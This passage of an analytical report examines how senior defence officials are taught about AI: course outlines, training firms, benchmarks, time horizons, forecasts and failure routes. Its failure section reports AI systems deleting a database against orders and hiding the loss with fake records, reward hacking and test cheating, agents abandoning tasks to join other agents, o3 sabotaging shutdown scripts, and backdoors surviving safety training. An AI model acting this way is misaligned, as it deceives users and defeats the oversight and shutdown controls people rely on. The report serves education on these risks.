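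Another Harvard course, *Leadership in Emerging Technology*, comes closer to addressing a route to catastrophe. It covers generative AI, autonomous systems and synthetic biology (the design of new biological parts or organisms), and trains participants to respond to a cyber incident. Covering both generative AI and synthetic biology would give a teacher an obvious reason to ask whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. But the course description presents AI as a driver of progress in biotechnology, and divides the risks into operational, geopolitical, security, legal and corporate ones.

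China teaches AI to people of much higher rank. The Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen most senior officials, holds regular study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi Jinping then gives a speech. It studied AI on 31 October 2018, when the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured, and again on 25 April 2025, when Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did. According to state media, Xi mostly called for faster development, but both times he also said AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and in 2025 he asked for systems for risk warning and emergency response.

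These sessions mention control more plainly than the American outlines do, but the comparison is uneven because state media publish a summary of Xi's speech and almost nothing of the lecture. The public record therefore covers what he told officials to do, but not what they learned. Chinese officials also use "controllable" to describe technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, which does not mean that an operator can stop it.

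### How far the outlines favour adoption

The table compares five American programmes for senior officials, three of which also admit foreigners as a matter of course.

| Programme | Length and cost | Audience | Methods | Topics | Catastrophic risk or loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan, AI for National Security Leaders | Three days; $5,900 | Senior military and civilian leaders, some from NATO countries | Lectures, case studies, group exercises, laboratory demonstration | AI basics, data, manipulation of AI systems, privacy, ethics, organisational change | No |
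| CDAO, Leading Data and AI-Enabled Organizations | Two or three days and 3–8 hours of reading; the CDAO paid tuition in the 2024 fiscal year | Generals, admirals and senior civilians, with a second version for the rank below | Case studies, discussion, group activities | AI techniques, data, funding, purchasing, workforce, ethics | No |
| Atlantic Council, Executive Training Course | Six hours; $600 for officials, $700 for academics and non-profit staff, $950 for industry | Senior and rising professionals in government, industry and research | Briefings, case studies, scenario exercises | Space, AI, cyber, competition between major powers, governance | Not by name, but "algorithmic escalation" is a theme |
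| NESA Center, April forum | Five days; no fee stated | Senior security professionals from 35 countries | Panels, discussion, tabletop exercises | Cyber defence, supply chains, digital infrastructure, AI | No |
| Harvard Kennedy School, Senior Executives in National and International Security | One week; $11,500 with housing and most meals | Generals, ministers, legislators, senior officials | Classes, seminars, discussion groups, exercises | World politics, economics, ethics, media, technology including AI | No |

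The outlines of university courses show that they promote the adoption of AI, but not that they treat risk as only a matter of bias, poor data and adversarial attack. Half of MIT's timetable concerns putting AI to work in an organisation. The CDAO's leaflet *Executive Training Series* (2023) promises to teach leaders to "champion data" and become savvy consumers of AI. Three of its six objectives concern the cost of data, preparing a workforce for AI, and funding and operating a system. Risk appears only in the sixth, where leaders balance it against innovation.

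The second part needs correcting. MIT lists adversarial attack, but neither MIT nor the CDAO lists bias, although their lessons on ethics very likely cover it. The CDAO's objectives present data quality as a matter of time and money. Knowing that cleaning data is slow and expensive helps an official plan a budget, but the official may not realise that a model trained on unsuitable data can do well in tests and still be wrong in the field. In this respect the CDAO's outline is narrower than the usual criticism of such courses suggests.

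A public outline does not show everything said in class. Organisers write it partly to attract participants and help them get approval. MIT Sloan includes advice on gaining a supervisor's support, and a supervisor is more likely to pay for a lesson on strategy than for one on human extinction. Teachers also answer questions on topics outside the outline, and 30 officials who had read the newspapers in 2026 would surely ask about AI agents that broke out of their test environments. MIT Sloan's list of benefits also includes "Counter AI-Driven Threats", which could cover misuse.

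These sources may also be out of date. The CDAO's objectives date from March 2023, and MIT's fullest public account of its course dates from June 2023. MIT's organisers said then that they would keep updating the curriculum to deal with generative AI. They may since have added material on AI agents and loss of control. If so, it is not prominent enough for a prospective participant to find.

A topic can also appear on a course outline but get little time, as the crowded timetable of the Atlantic Council's course shows. Finding out what a course teaches about catastrophe would require the slides, the case studies, the instructions for the group exercises, and a record of how many minutes each subject received. The exercises matter most, because officials spend hours on them and have to reach a decision. For example, a group that has to write a shutdown plan must think about loss of control,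 which a lecturer can cover in a sentence.

### Gladstone AI's training

Gladstone AI, a small American firm, teaches officials about advanced AI and publicly warns that the technology could cause a catastrophe. The firm says hundreds of Pentagon staff, including generals and admirals, have taken its course. It does not appear to have published a syllabus, and no independent source appears to confirm the number or the ranks.

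Some of the claim is plausible. TIME described Gladstone in 2024 as a four-person company that runs technical briefings on AI for government employees. Four people could teach several hundred in a year or two, since ten classes of 30 would be enough. Jeremie Harris, the chief executive, said in GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction* that the firm had briefed people from cabinet secretaries to working-level officers. That was Harris's own description, and a briefing for a cabinet secretary may last 20 minutes.

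The strongest endorsement comes from Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security. He said that Gladstone had been instrumental in informing the department's leaders about advanced AI, and had helped them prepare for generative AI well before ChatGPT appeared. His statement has some weight because he names the department and the period. But it appears in a press release by Gladstone AI (2024) and concerns Homeland Security, not the Pentagon. He also does not describe a course or any decision that the leaders made differently.

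The best public guide to what Gladstone probably teaches is its report on advanced AI for the State Department, released on 11 March 2024. The department commissioned it in November 2022, which Harris says was a month before ChatGPT's launch. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) gives the report's price as $250,000 and its authors as Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, who drew on more than 200 interviews. They defined catastrophic risks to include events as severe as human extinction.

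Jeremie Harris told GZERO that leading companies are racing to build AI as capable as people, which leaves them less time and money for safety. He said nobody has the technical means to ensure that such systems can be controlled or to prevent people from turning them into weapons. His argument covers both loss of control and misuse, and connects them to competitive pressure, which officials know from arms races. For the report, the firm ran workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find faults in its analysis. A course built on this material would address catastrophe much more directly than MIT's outline does.

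The argument is also open to dispute, and a course should make that clear. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also described many real-world threats. Harris himself conceded to GZERO that "we can't be certain", though he thought growing evidence pointed to severe risks. The way Gladstone's teachers present the evidence will affect whether a general leaves the class aware of that uncertainty or only alarmed.

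### Mark Beall and the Pentagon's education strategy

Beall connects Gladstone with the Pentagon's AI education strategy, which made senior leaders a priority. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall* credits him with leading the strategy's design and implementation. He was the first director of strategy and policy at the JAIC. Before co-founding Gladstone, according to Catholic University of America's *Generative AI and National Security*, he was a senior programme manager at Amazon Web Services, where he ran a platform that helped defence contractors use Amazon's cloud for classified work.

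In 2020 the Pentagon issued its strategy, which gave priority to senior leaders and called for most course content to come from industry. Gladstone was founded the next year, according to GZERO. It offered generals AI training of the kind that one of its founders had helped the Pentagon decide to buy.

This sequence explains how a four-person company could find an audience at the top of the Pentagon. It is not evidence that Beall steered a contract to Gladstone, or that the department used the firm's course to meet its requirement for Lead AI. His experience may also have improved the course, since he knew what senior leaders were missing. Thunderbird and Catholic University both introduce Beall as Gladstone's chief executive, but Jeremie Harris held that title by the time the State Department report came out, so Beall's role in the current course is uncertain.

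### The Capitol forum

On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science-policy non-profit, and the Future of Life Institute held a forum in the US Capitol on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute became widely known in 2023 for an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

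The forum resembled a consultation more than a course. Participants received papers to read beforehand and discussed them at a roundtable. The Federation of American Scientists then published *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), which sets out what the organisers heard and lists policy options. Officials can learn a lot from such a discussion, particularly from hearing experts disagree. But the organisers were collecting ideas as well as teaching, and a list of policy options doesn't show what participants learned.

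A full day on the same subject, possibly the same event, drew 97 people. The Federation of American Scientists invited experts from universities, industry and government to its *AGI and Global Risks Convening* to discuss the large-scale risks of AGI and how to manage them. Mixing experts with officials makes for better discussion than a class of beginners, but it also makes attendance figures a poor guide to how many senior officials were taught.

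The forum was part of an 18-month project that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute concluded in May 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The reports in FAS's *AI & Global Risk Gala* deal separately with nuclear command, military use of AI, biological risks, cyber risks and AGI. That division would suit a course for officials, since each subject matches an existing part of government. A nuclear commander could start with early warning, and a health-security official with pathogens, before having to form a view on AGI.

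The project's last event for policymakers, on 20 May 2026, took four hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026). The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes a one-hour session for senators, planned for 16 September 2026, at which Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra would speak about the risks of AI. An hour is enough to persuade a senator that the subject is serious, but too short to practise questioning a claim that a system is safe, which a three-day course has time for.

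### What the providers stand to gain

MIT charges $5,900 per participant, so a class of 30 brings in $177,000 before costs. Harvard gives discounts to groups of five or more. A provider that depends on returning customers has a reason to keep participants satisfied, and it is easier to do that by giving them a strategy for their unit than by raising doubts about a system they have already bought.

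MIT has ties to the Pentagon beyond course fees. The Air Force and MIT jointly run the AI Accelerator, where the course began. Chase reports that Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre at MIT, helped to host the course. In 2023 the CDAO was opening MIT Horizon, a library of articles, videos and podcasts on new technology, to the whole department. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins also does most of its work for the government. These institutions have little to gain from teaching generals to turn down AI projects, though none of this shows that a professor left out a risk to please a client.

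The Pentagon, as the customer, may influence the courses' emphasis more than the teachers do. It created the CDAO to speed up its adoption of data and AI, and the CDAO wrote the learning objectives, chose the universities and, in the 2024 fiscal year, paid participants' tuition but not their travel costs. The CDAO's objectives and MIT's course both include ethics, but the first half of MIT's course also covers two other pitfalls, adversarial manipulation and privacy, that the objectives don't mention. This suggests that the professors added warnings the CDAO hadn't asked for by name. The Pentagon could probably get a lesson on loss of control by writing it into the objectives.

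Companies have a more direct interest when their own people teach. Three Silicon Valley entrepreneurs spoke at the first CDAO course, alongside staff of the Defense Innovation Unit, whose job is to bring such companies' products into the armed forces. Entrepreneurs know firsthand how their systems fail, and some will say so, but they are also talking to potential buyers. Schehl does not name the entrepreneurs or their companies, so readers of his account cannot tell what they had to sell.

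Gladstone has competing financial interests because it profits both when the government uses AI and when officials worry about AI and need briefings. It sells training, consulting and AI products, and says it was the first company to deliver an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to the Air Force. TIME noted that its State Department report recommended heavy government investment in educating officials about the technology, a service Gladstone provides. The firm takes no venture capital or donations, so it does not depend on investors in AI companies, but it earns most of its money from government and therefore depends on the officials it teaches.

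Gladstone also campaigns for AI legislation. In June 2024 it urged Congress to license AI developers, make them liable for accidents and misuse, and protect whistleblowers. Its State Department report proposed that the government urgently consider a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty. The firm promised "objective insights" in a series of briefings that began with a guide to such legislation. Its account of the risks could still be right, but a general needs to be able to tell the evidence on risk from the case for a particular law, and a teacher who holds strong views on the law may not separate the two clearly.

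The Future of Life Institute has a similar interest in policy, though it does not sell AI. Among groups that favor adoption, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group concerned with American competitiveness in technology, offers a five-hour online course for national-security staff of any rank. One of the course's stated aims is to teach learners how to advocate AI adoption at their agency. Because it states this aim, the course is easier to judge than one that leaves its purpose unstated.

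A department that commissions a course can limit these biases fairly easily. It can ask each lecturer to declare contracts, investments and campaigns, and have an AI vendor and a critic discuss the same proposal in front of the class. The participants would then have to decide who had the better evidence, as they must when their own staff and a contractor disagree.

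## How AI capabilities are explained to leaders without technical training

To judge whether a vendor or a critic has better evidence about an AI system, an official needs a rough idea of how developers build a language model, how other software turns it into an agent, and what a test score can show. It makes sense to teach these topics in that order because a score means little to someone who doesn't know what produced it.

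### From predicting text to using tools

A language model is a program that uses billions of numbers to predict text. The numbers start out random. During training, the computer guesses the next word or part of a word in a passage, compares its guess with the original, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this across trillions of words. Predicting the next line of a repair manual requires some information about engines, so the model picks up a great deal of usable knowledge. Nobody enters that knowledge item by item or can list it afterwards, so a supplier has to test a model to find out what it can do.

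At this stage the model only continues the text it receives. Developers train it further with examples of helpful answers and with people's ratings. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when a computer can check many answers quickly, as it can with code that has to pass a test but not with predictions about whether an ally will keep its word. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that programming and mathematics skills had recently improved faster, but warned that improvement may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It is therefore useful to ask whether a computer could check the work involved in any claimed skill.

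More computing power lets developers train larger models on more text, and prediction errors fall fairly steadily as they do so. It also allows more reinforcement learning and lets a finished model work through more intermediate steps before answering, so the same model can do better or worse depending on how much computing power its operator uses. But falling prediction error does not show which practical skills will improve next, so a minister who hears about a bigger data centre can expect better models without knowing which tasks they will do better.

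A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, often called a scaffold or harness. In the earlier example of the general's network agent, the scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a search for failed logins since midnight. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model produces a final report or reaches a limit on time or money. Whoever configures the scaffold determines which files the agent can open and which commands need a person's approval, so a review of the model alone does not cover those settings.

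Modest gains in reliability matter a lot when an agent works through a long loop of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its errors, it completes a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the task about 95 per cent of the time. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, concluded in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that models had become able to complete longer tasks mainly because they were more reliable and recovered better from mistakes, and also because they had improved at reasoning and using tools.

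### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The headline score often leaves out details that matter to a buyer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. OpenAI published the comparison, and the scores included credit for partly finished assignments. OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks, while Anthropic's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. The claim may still be right, but a supply officer who needs completed forms should ask how often the model finishes the whole task.

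An average can also hide inconsistency. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, which draws on TechCrunch, describes ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving email, calendars and receipts. The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. About 10 per cent of attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents failed to spot and conceal a confidential bank token in 18.6 per cent of attempts.

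The same test illustrates the scaffold's effect. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 per cent in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1 per cent in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lower in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the scaffold, though less so for the stronger models. An official reviewing an approval request should therefore ask whether anyone tested the model with the tools, permissions and documents it will have on the command's network.

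### Two documented teaching choices

*Educating Senior Service College Students on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Ward, 2021) describes how the National War College chose its AI material. The college runs a ten-month master's programme for future senior leaders, and its dean had asked Ward to add something on disruptive technology. Ward compared a list of emerging military technologies with a list of commercial ones, found AI and quantum computing on both, and chose AI. The lesson aimed to teach students the vocabulary and concepts of AI and machine learning, and the technology's present and possible uses, with "some of the limitations and concerns".

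Ward allowed one or two lessons for this, with readings, a guest speaker and a seminar. A group exercise was also possible, but Ward warned that it would take a lot of class time, and a war college has to cut existing material to add a subject. A three-day course gives a general more time for AI than these students had.

Both objectives are weak because they use the verb "understand", and an instructor can't observe understanding. Ward's seminar questions require more of students. For one, students must say which vulnerability worries them most, such as bias or brittleness (failure in unfamiliar conditions), and explain why. But a student could answer well without ever having examined a test result. An instructor could check the same knowledge by giving participants a vendor's claim and asking them for two facts they would need before relying on it.

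DVIDS reports that instructors in the staff college's 48-hour elective on building agents began by asking how many people knew how their rifle worked, then promised to explain AI in the same depth. Nearly two-thirds of the students had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda, a student from Zambia, built an agent to help soldiers understand doctrine and said his main lesson was to start with the problem rather than the tool.

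The rifle comparison makes AI somewhat less mysterious and helps soldiers see that they can learn how a tool works and how it fails. But it is misleading because a soldier notices at once when a rifle jams, whereas a false answer from a language model can look exactly like a true one. Nobody can explain what each number in a large model does the way an armourer can explain each part of a rifle.

The instructors described the agents as "no-cost" software, which leaves out the work of testing and maintaining them after their builders change posts. Completing an agent shows that a student can build one but not how often it is wrong, and the instructors gave DVIDS no error rates.

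### Lecture, demonstration and hands-on use

A lecture is the quickest way to explain definitions and rates, but a rate like "succeeds half the time" remains abstract to people who have never watched a system fail.

A live demonstration corrects that but can make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed in about half of its demonstrations, and a presenter who has rehearsed can improve those odds by choosing the task. Repeating one task only partly solves the problem, because reliability varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A class should therefore see several different tasks, preferably from participants' own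 work, and write down a prediction before each one.

Hands-on use lets officials choose the tasks, but in a short session they mostly try small ones, such as summarising a memo. They may also use an older model with fewer tools than the frontier systems they will have to judge. Officials can come away dismissing AI altogether after a poor summary, or trusting it with much longer work after a good one.

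Participants who build something may also learn less if they hand the mental effort to AI, a risk that Augier and Porchia call "cognitive offloading" in *AI in Military Education*. They cite research on science teaching in which people mistook short-term performance for learning. An officer who lets a model write an agent's instructions may finish with a working agent and little idea of why it works. The instructor can check the officer's understanding by presenting a case where the agent fails and asking the officer to explain the failure without AI help.

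### A worked lesson: the 12-hour task

When staff tell a general that a new model "can do 12-hour tasks", the claim is usually based on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer:

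P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" for 50 per cent success. For 80 per cent the figure was about three hours, or four in the version of the chart used by Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. With 16 and four hours, k is 1, and the odds of success are simply 16 divided by the length of the task in hours. For a 12-hour task the odds are 16 to 12, a 57 per cent chance. For a one-hour task they are 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. (The three-hour figure changes the first answer only to 56 per cent.)

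Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50 per cent success does not address reliable performance at all. The formula supports his concern, because on the same curve success reaches 99 per cent only when tasks are as short as about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

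METR's tasks also differ from most military work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of the tasks, that none involves other agents, and that very few carry a penalty for mistakes. People defending a network under attack face an opponent, and some of their mistakes can't be undone.

| What staff may tell the general | Does the 16-hour figure support it? |
|---|---|
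| The model has a better than even chance at a clearly defined software task that takes an expert 12 hours. | Yes, if the task and the scaffold resemble those in the test. |
| It can work alone for 12 hours. | No. The hours are human time. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. |
| It can replace 12 hours of our best analyst's work. | No. METR's experts were new to each task, while the analyst already knows the network. |
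| It can take over our 100 hours of cyber work. | Not by itself. If that work is 100 separate one-hour checks, the one-hour success rate applies, and about six checks would go wrong. |
| It is just as good at intelligence assessments. | No. METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. |
| It is safe to leave unattended. | No. The horizon does not measure the harm done when the model fails. |

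The figures are uncertain. METR put an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show its upper limit. When METR (2026) introduced its enlarged set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

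The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. However, equal multiples of the horizon can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

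A result can also depend on what the tester counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The lowest figure is the relevant one for a general who wants a tool that does its assigned job, but a general who wants to know what a model might manage by breaking the rules needs to consider the highest.

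### The newest figures and real work

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50 per cent success rate. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months.

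The models did worse on work in the update that needs judgement, which fits the earlier point about work that a machine can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Figures from inside AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These real tasks were ten to twenty times shorter than the week-long tasks on which METR's test found a similar success rate. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring a model's training to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that runs a model. Naam estimates the time horizon at 80 per cent success to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI,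 after adjusting its data upwards, and nine minutes for Google.

Part of the gap arises because company researchers already know their projects, so they need less time for a task than METR's newcomers would. The rest probably comes from unclear instructions and goals that are hard to score, both of which are also common in a headquarters. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March, so an official should not read the lower numbers as a sign of stagnation.

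### Forecasts that disagree by decades

One lecturer may tell a class that AI could outperform people at nearly everything in 2027, and another may put that after 2050. Having participants work out why the two disagree is more useful than averaging their estimates, which gives a date neither lecturer believes.

Forecasters who predict when advanced AI will arrive often have different events in mind. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks, and other forecasters may include physical work. A single year also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone whose best guess is 2045 may still see a one-in-ten chance by 2030, and armed forces prepare for less likely events than that.

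Forecasts may also differ because they start from different measurements. Participants can see this by estimating when AI will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a full working year, or 2,000 hours. If AI has an even chance at 40-hour tasks in November 2026, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, the answer is mid-2028. With the seven-month doubling time that METR found for the years since 2019, it is early 2030. If the starting length is three hours, which is closer to OpenAI's results on real work, the two rates give autumn 2029 and spring 2032. All four dates assume that the trend continues. Differences of decades come mostly from doubts about that assumption, or about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement.

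The class should also hear the most alarming views and learn how other experts regard them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine says that predicting an overthrow so soon is an outlier view even among people who fear an AI takeover. It also describes those people as a small world, so three worried quotations from them should not be counted as three independent assessments.

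The main new evidence behind the alarm was a METR study, which found that AI development at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted the most important data, and a teacher who presents the finding should say so.

Past forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest 50 per cent horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast already felt much too conservative. By contrast, Naam notes that a fast scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had AI completing months-long software tasks by now.

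Officials can act without settling the dispute over how fast AI will progress. Zvi argues that a plan should work whether or not very rapid progress comes in 2027, and participants can apply this standard to their own decisions. A tested way to shut down an agent is worth having under any forecast. A ten-year contract built around today's models works well only if progress is slow, so it needs a clause that lets the department end it early.

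### Keeping a syllabus current

If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a figure an instructor puts in a syllabus a year ahead will be too low by a factor of ten when the class meets. If they double every seven months, it will still be too low by a factor of three. General statements also go out of date. Ward's 2021 description of AI as "constrained to a specific task" was reasonable for most systems then, but would badly mislead a class about the general-purpose models of 2026. An official who rejected an agent as too expensive may also need to reconsider, because in OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost.

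A course can stay current by teaching a fixed set of skills with examples that can be updated. An objective such as "explain what a 50 per cent horizon does and does not show about a proposed use" will last for years because it does not depend on a particular model. The organisers can leave a blank page for current figures and have one instructor fill it in the week before the course, with a date and a source for each number. The same instructor should rerun every demonstration on the model that participants have.

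The staff college's instructors expect each new class to arrive knowing more about AI, so they are moving some of the elective's first lessons into the course that all students take. A short course for generals has no earlier course to move its basics into, but its organizers could send out a few questions beforehand and drop the material most participants already know.

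## How failures and routes to catastrophe are explained

Officials need to know how AI systems fail as well as what they can do. Four failures are worth teaching by name: confident error, manipulation by an adversary, pursuit of a score instead of the intended goal, and action beyond what people authorised. An instructor can describe a documented case of each in a few minutes. None of those cases was a catastrophe, so a course also has to explain what else would have to happen for a failure to cause mass harm.

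### Four failures and the question to ask about each

A confident error is a false or faulty answer that looks just like a good one. In 2025 an AI coding assistant wiped a live database and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored, which delayed the recovery, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The study also cites an analysis of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code, which found security weaknesses in about 12 per cent of the code. Insecure code can run normally, so users can't detect the weakness by watching it work. Officials should ask, "How would we find out that this answer is wrong, and how soon?"

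An adversary can manipulate an AI system by controlling what it learns from or reads. In an experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they encountered a hidden trigger. The behaviour survived later safety training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise a test and hide the behaviour better. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment is evidence that a planted trigger can survive safety training, but not that any foreign service has planted one.

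Text that a system reads while it works can also divert it from its task. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents found messages from other agents during a test and dropped their own tasks to join those agents. A hostile intelligence service could leave text in the same way. An official should ask, "Who outside this command can put text or data in front of the system, and did the testers try doing so?"

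Developers train and test models by scoring them, and a model can find a way to score well without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes asking an agent, during training, to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, which made the agent more likely to use the same trick again. Officers will recognise the pattern from units that improve their readiness figures without becoming any readier. The question to ask is what exactly earns the system a good score, and how it could earn that score without doing the job.

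The coding assistant that gave the false answer about the database had already exceeded its authority by deleting the data after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. After the deletion, it created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss. The instruction failed because the assistant was still technically able to delete the database.

Instructions to accept being switched off can fail too. In early trials by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage, but some models still did it. Officials should therefore ask which of their limits on a system are only instructions, and which would hold if the system ignored them.

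### From failure to catastrophe

Participants can dispute a chain of steps more easily than a prediction of disaster. The table breaks four routes to catastrophe into steps and marks the step in each route with the weakest evidence.

| Route | Steps | Least certain link |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Someone wants to cause mass illness; an AI model helps; the person succeeds in the laboratory and releases a pathogen; the outbreak outruns the response. | Whether a model's help lets people do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. |
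| Cyber misuse | An attacker directs AI agents at a network; they break in and reach the systems that run an essential service; the service fails and stays down. | Whether a break-in leads to a failure that is wide and long enough to cost many lives. |
| Loss of control | A system pursues an aim that its operators did not intend; it gains access and resources; people notice too late or cannot stop it; the harm spreads. | Whether the system could keep going against a determined effort to stop it. |
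| Military escalation | A system misreads a rival's move; officers under time pressure accept its warning and act; the rival responds; the exchange grows. | Whether people on both sides would act on the false warning before checking it. |

The evidence for the early steps of the cyber route is now strong. In July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's live systems without a person directing them, and OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately. But the company found the intrusion and rebuilt the affected machines, so the incident provides little evidence about the last steps. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but it used familiar techniques. On that view, much of the defence is also familiar, such as isolating programs and using passwords that expire quickly.

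CNAS judged in June 2024 that AI did not yet significantly change the risk of catastrophe in any one field. A course should no longer teach that judgement as current, at least for cyber attacks.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a disaster once something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or a malfunction, so loss of control does not require a machine that hates people or wants power. A general who finds talk of machine goals far-fetched can still accept that a malfunction could be the trigger, and the safeguards against both are largely the same.

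Those safeguards are also under officials' control. Stix and colleagues suggest reviewing the system's purpose, where it will run, which tools it has, and what it may do with them without approval. In the earlier example, the general could deny the network agent permission to delete files, whatever experts eventually conclude about its goals.

Control can also be lost gradually. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, distinguishes active loss of control, in which the system undermines its overseers, from passive loss, in which people stop overseeing it properly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate this with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gave up power to the party step by step until the system existed mainly to preserve itself. The comparison may appeal to officials who know more history than computing. But people with ambitions ran the Soviet state, so the comparison isn't evidence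 that software would develop similar aims.

The evidence is thinnest for escalation, because no AI system is known to have started an armed exchange. CNAS points to past incidents in nuclear command as a warning and lists conditions that would make such an exchange more likely. These include automation bias and tight coupling, in which the parts of a system are so closely linked that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A commander can loosen the coupling by requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor and setting a minimum time for human review. Both measures would slow the response to a real attack, and that trade-off is a good subject for class discussion.

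### Three frameworks and where they differ

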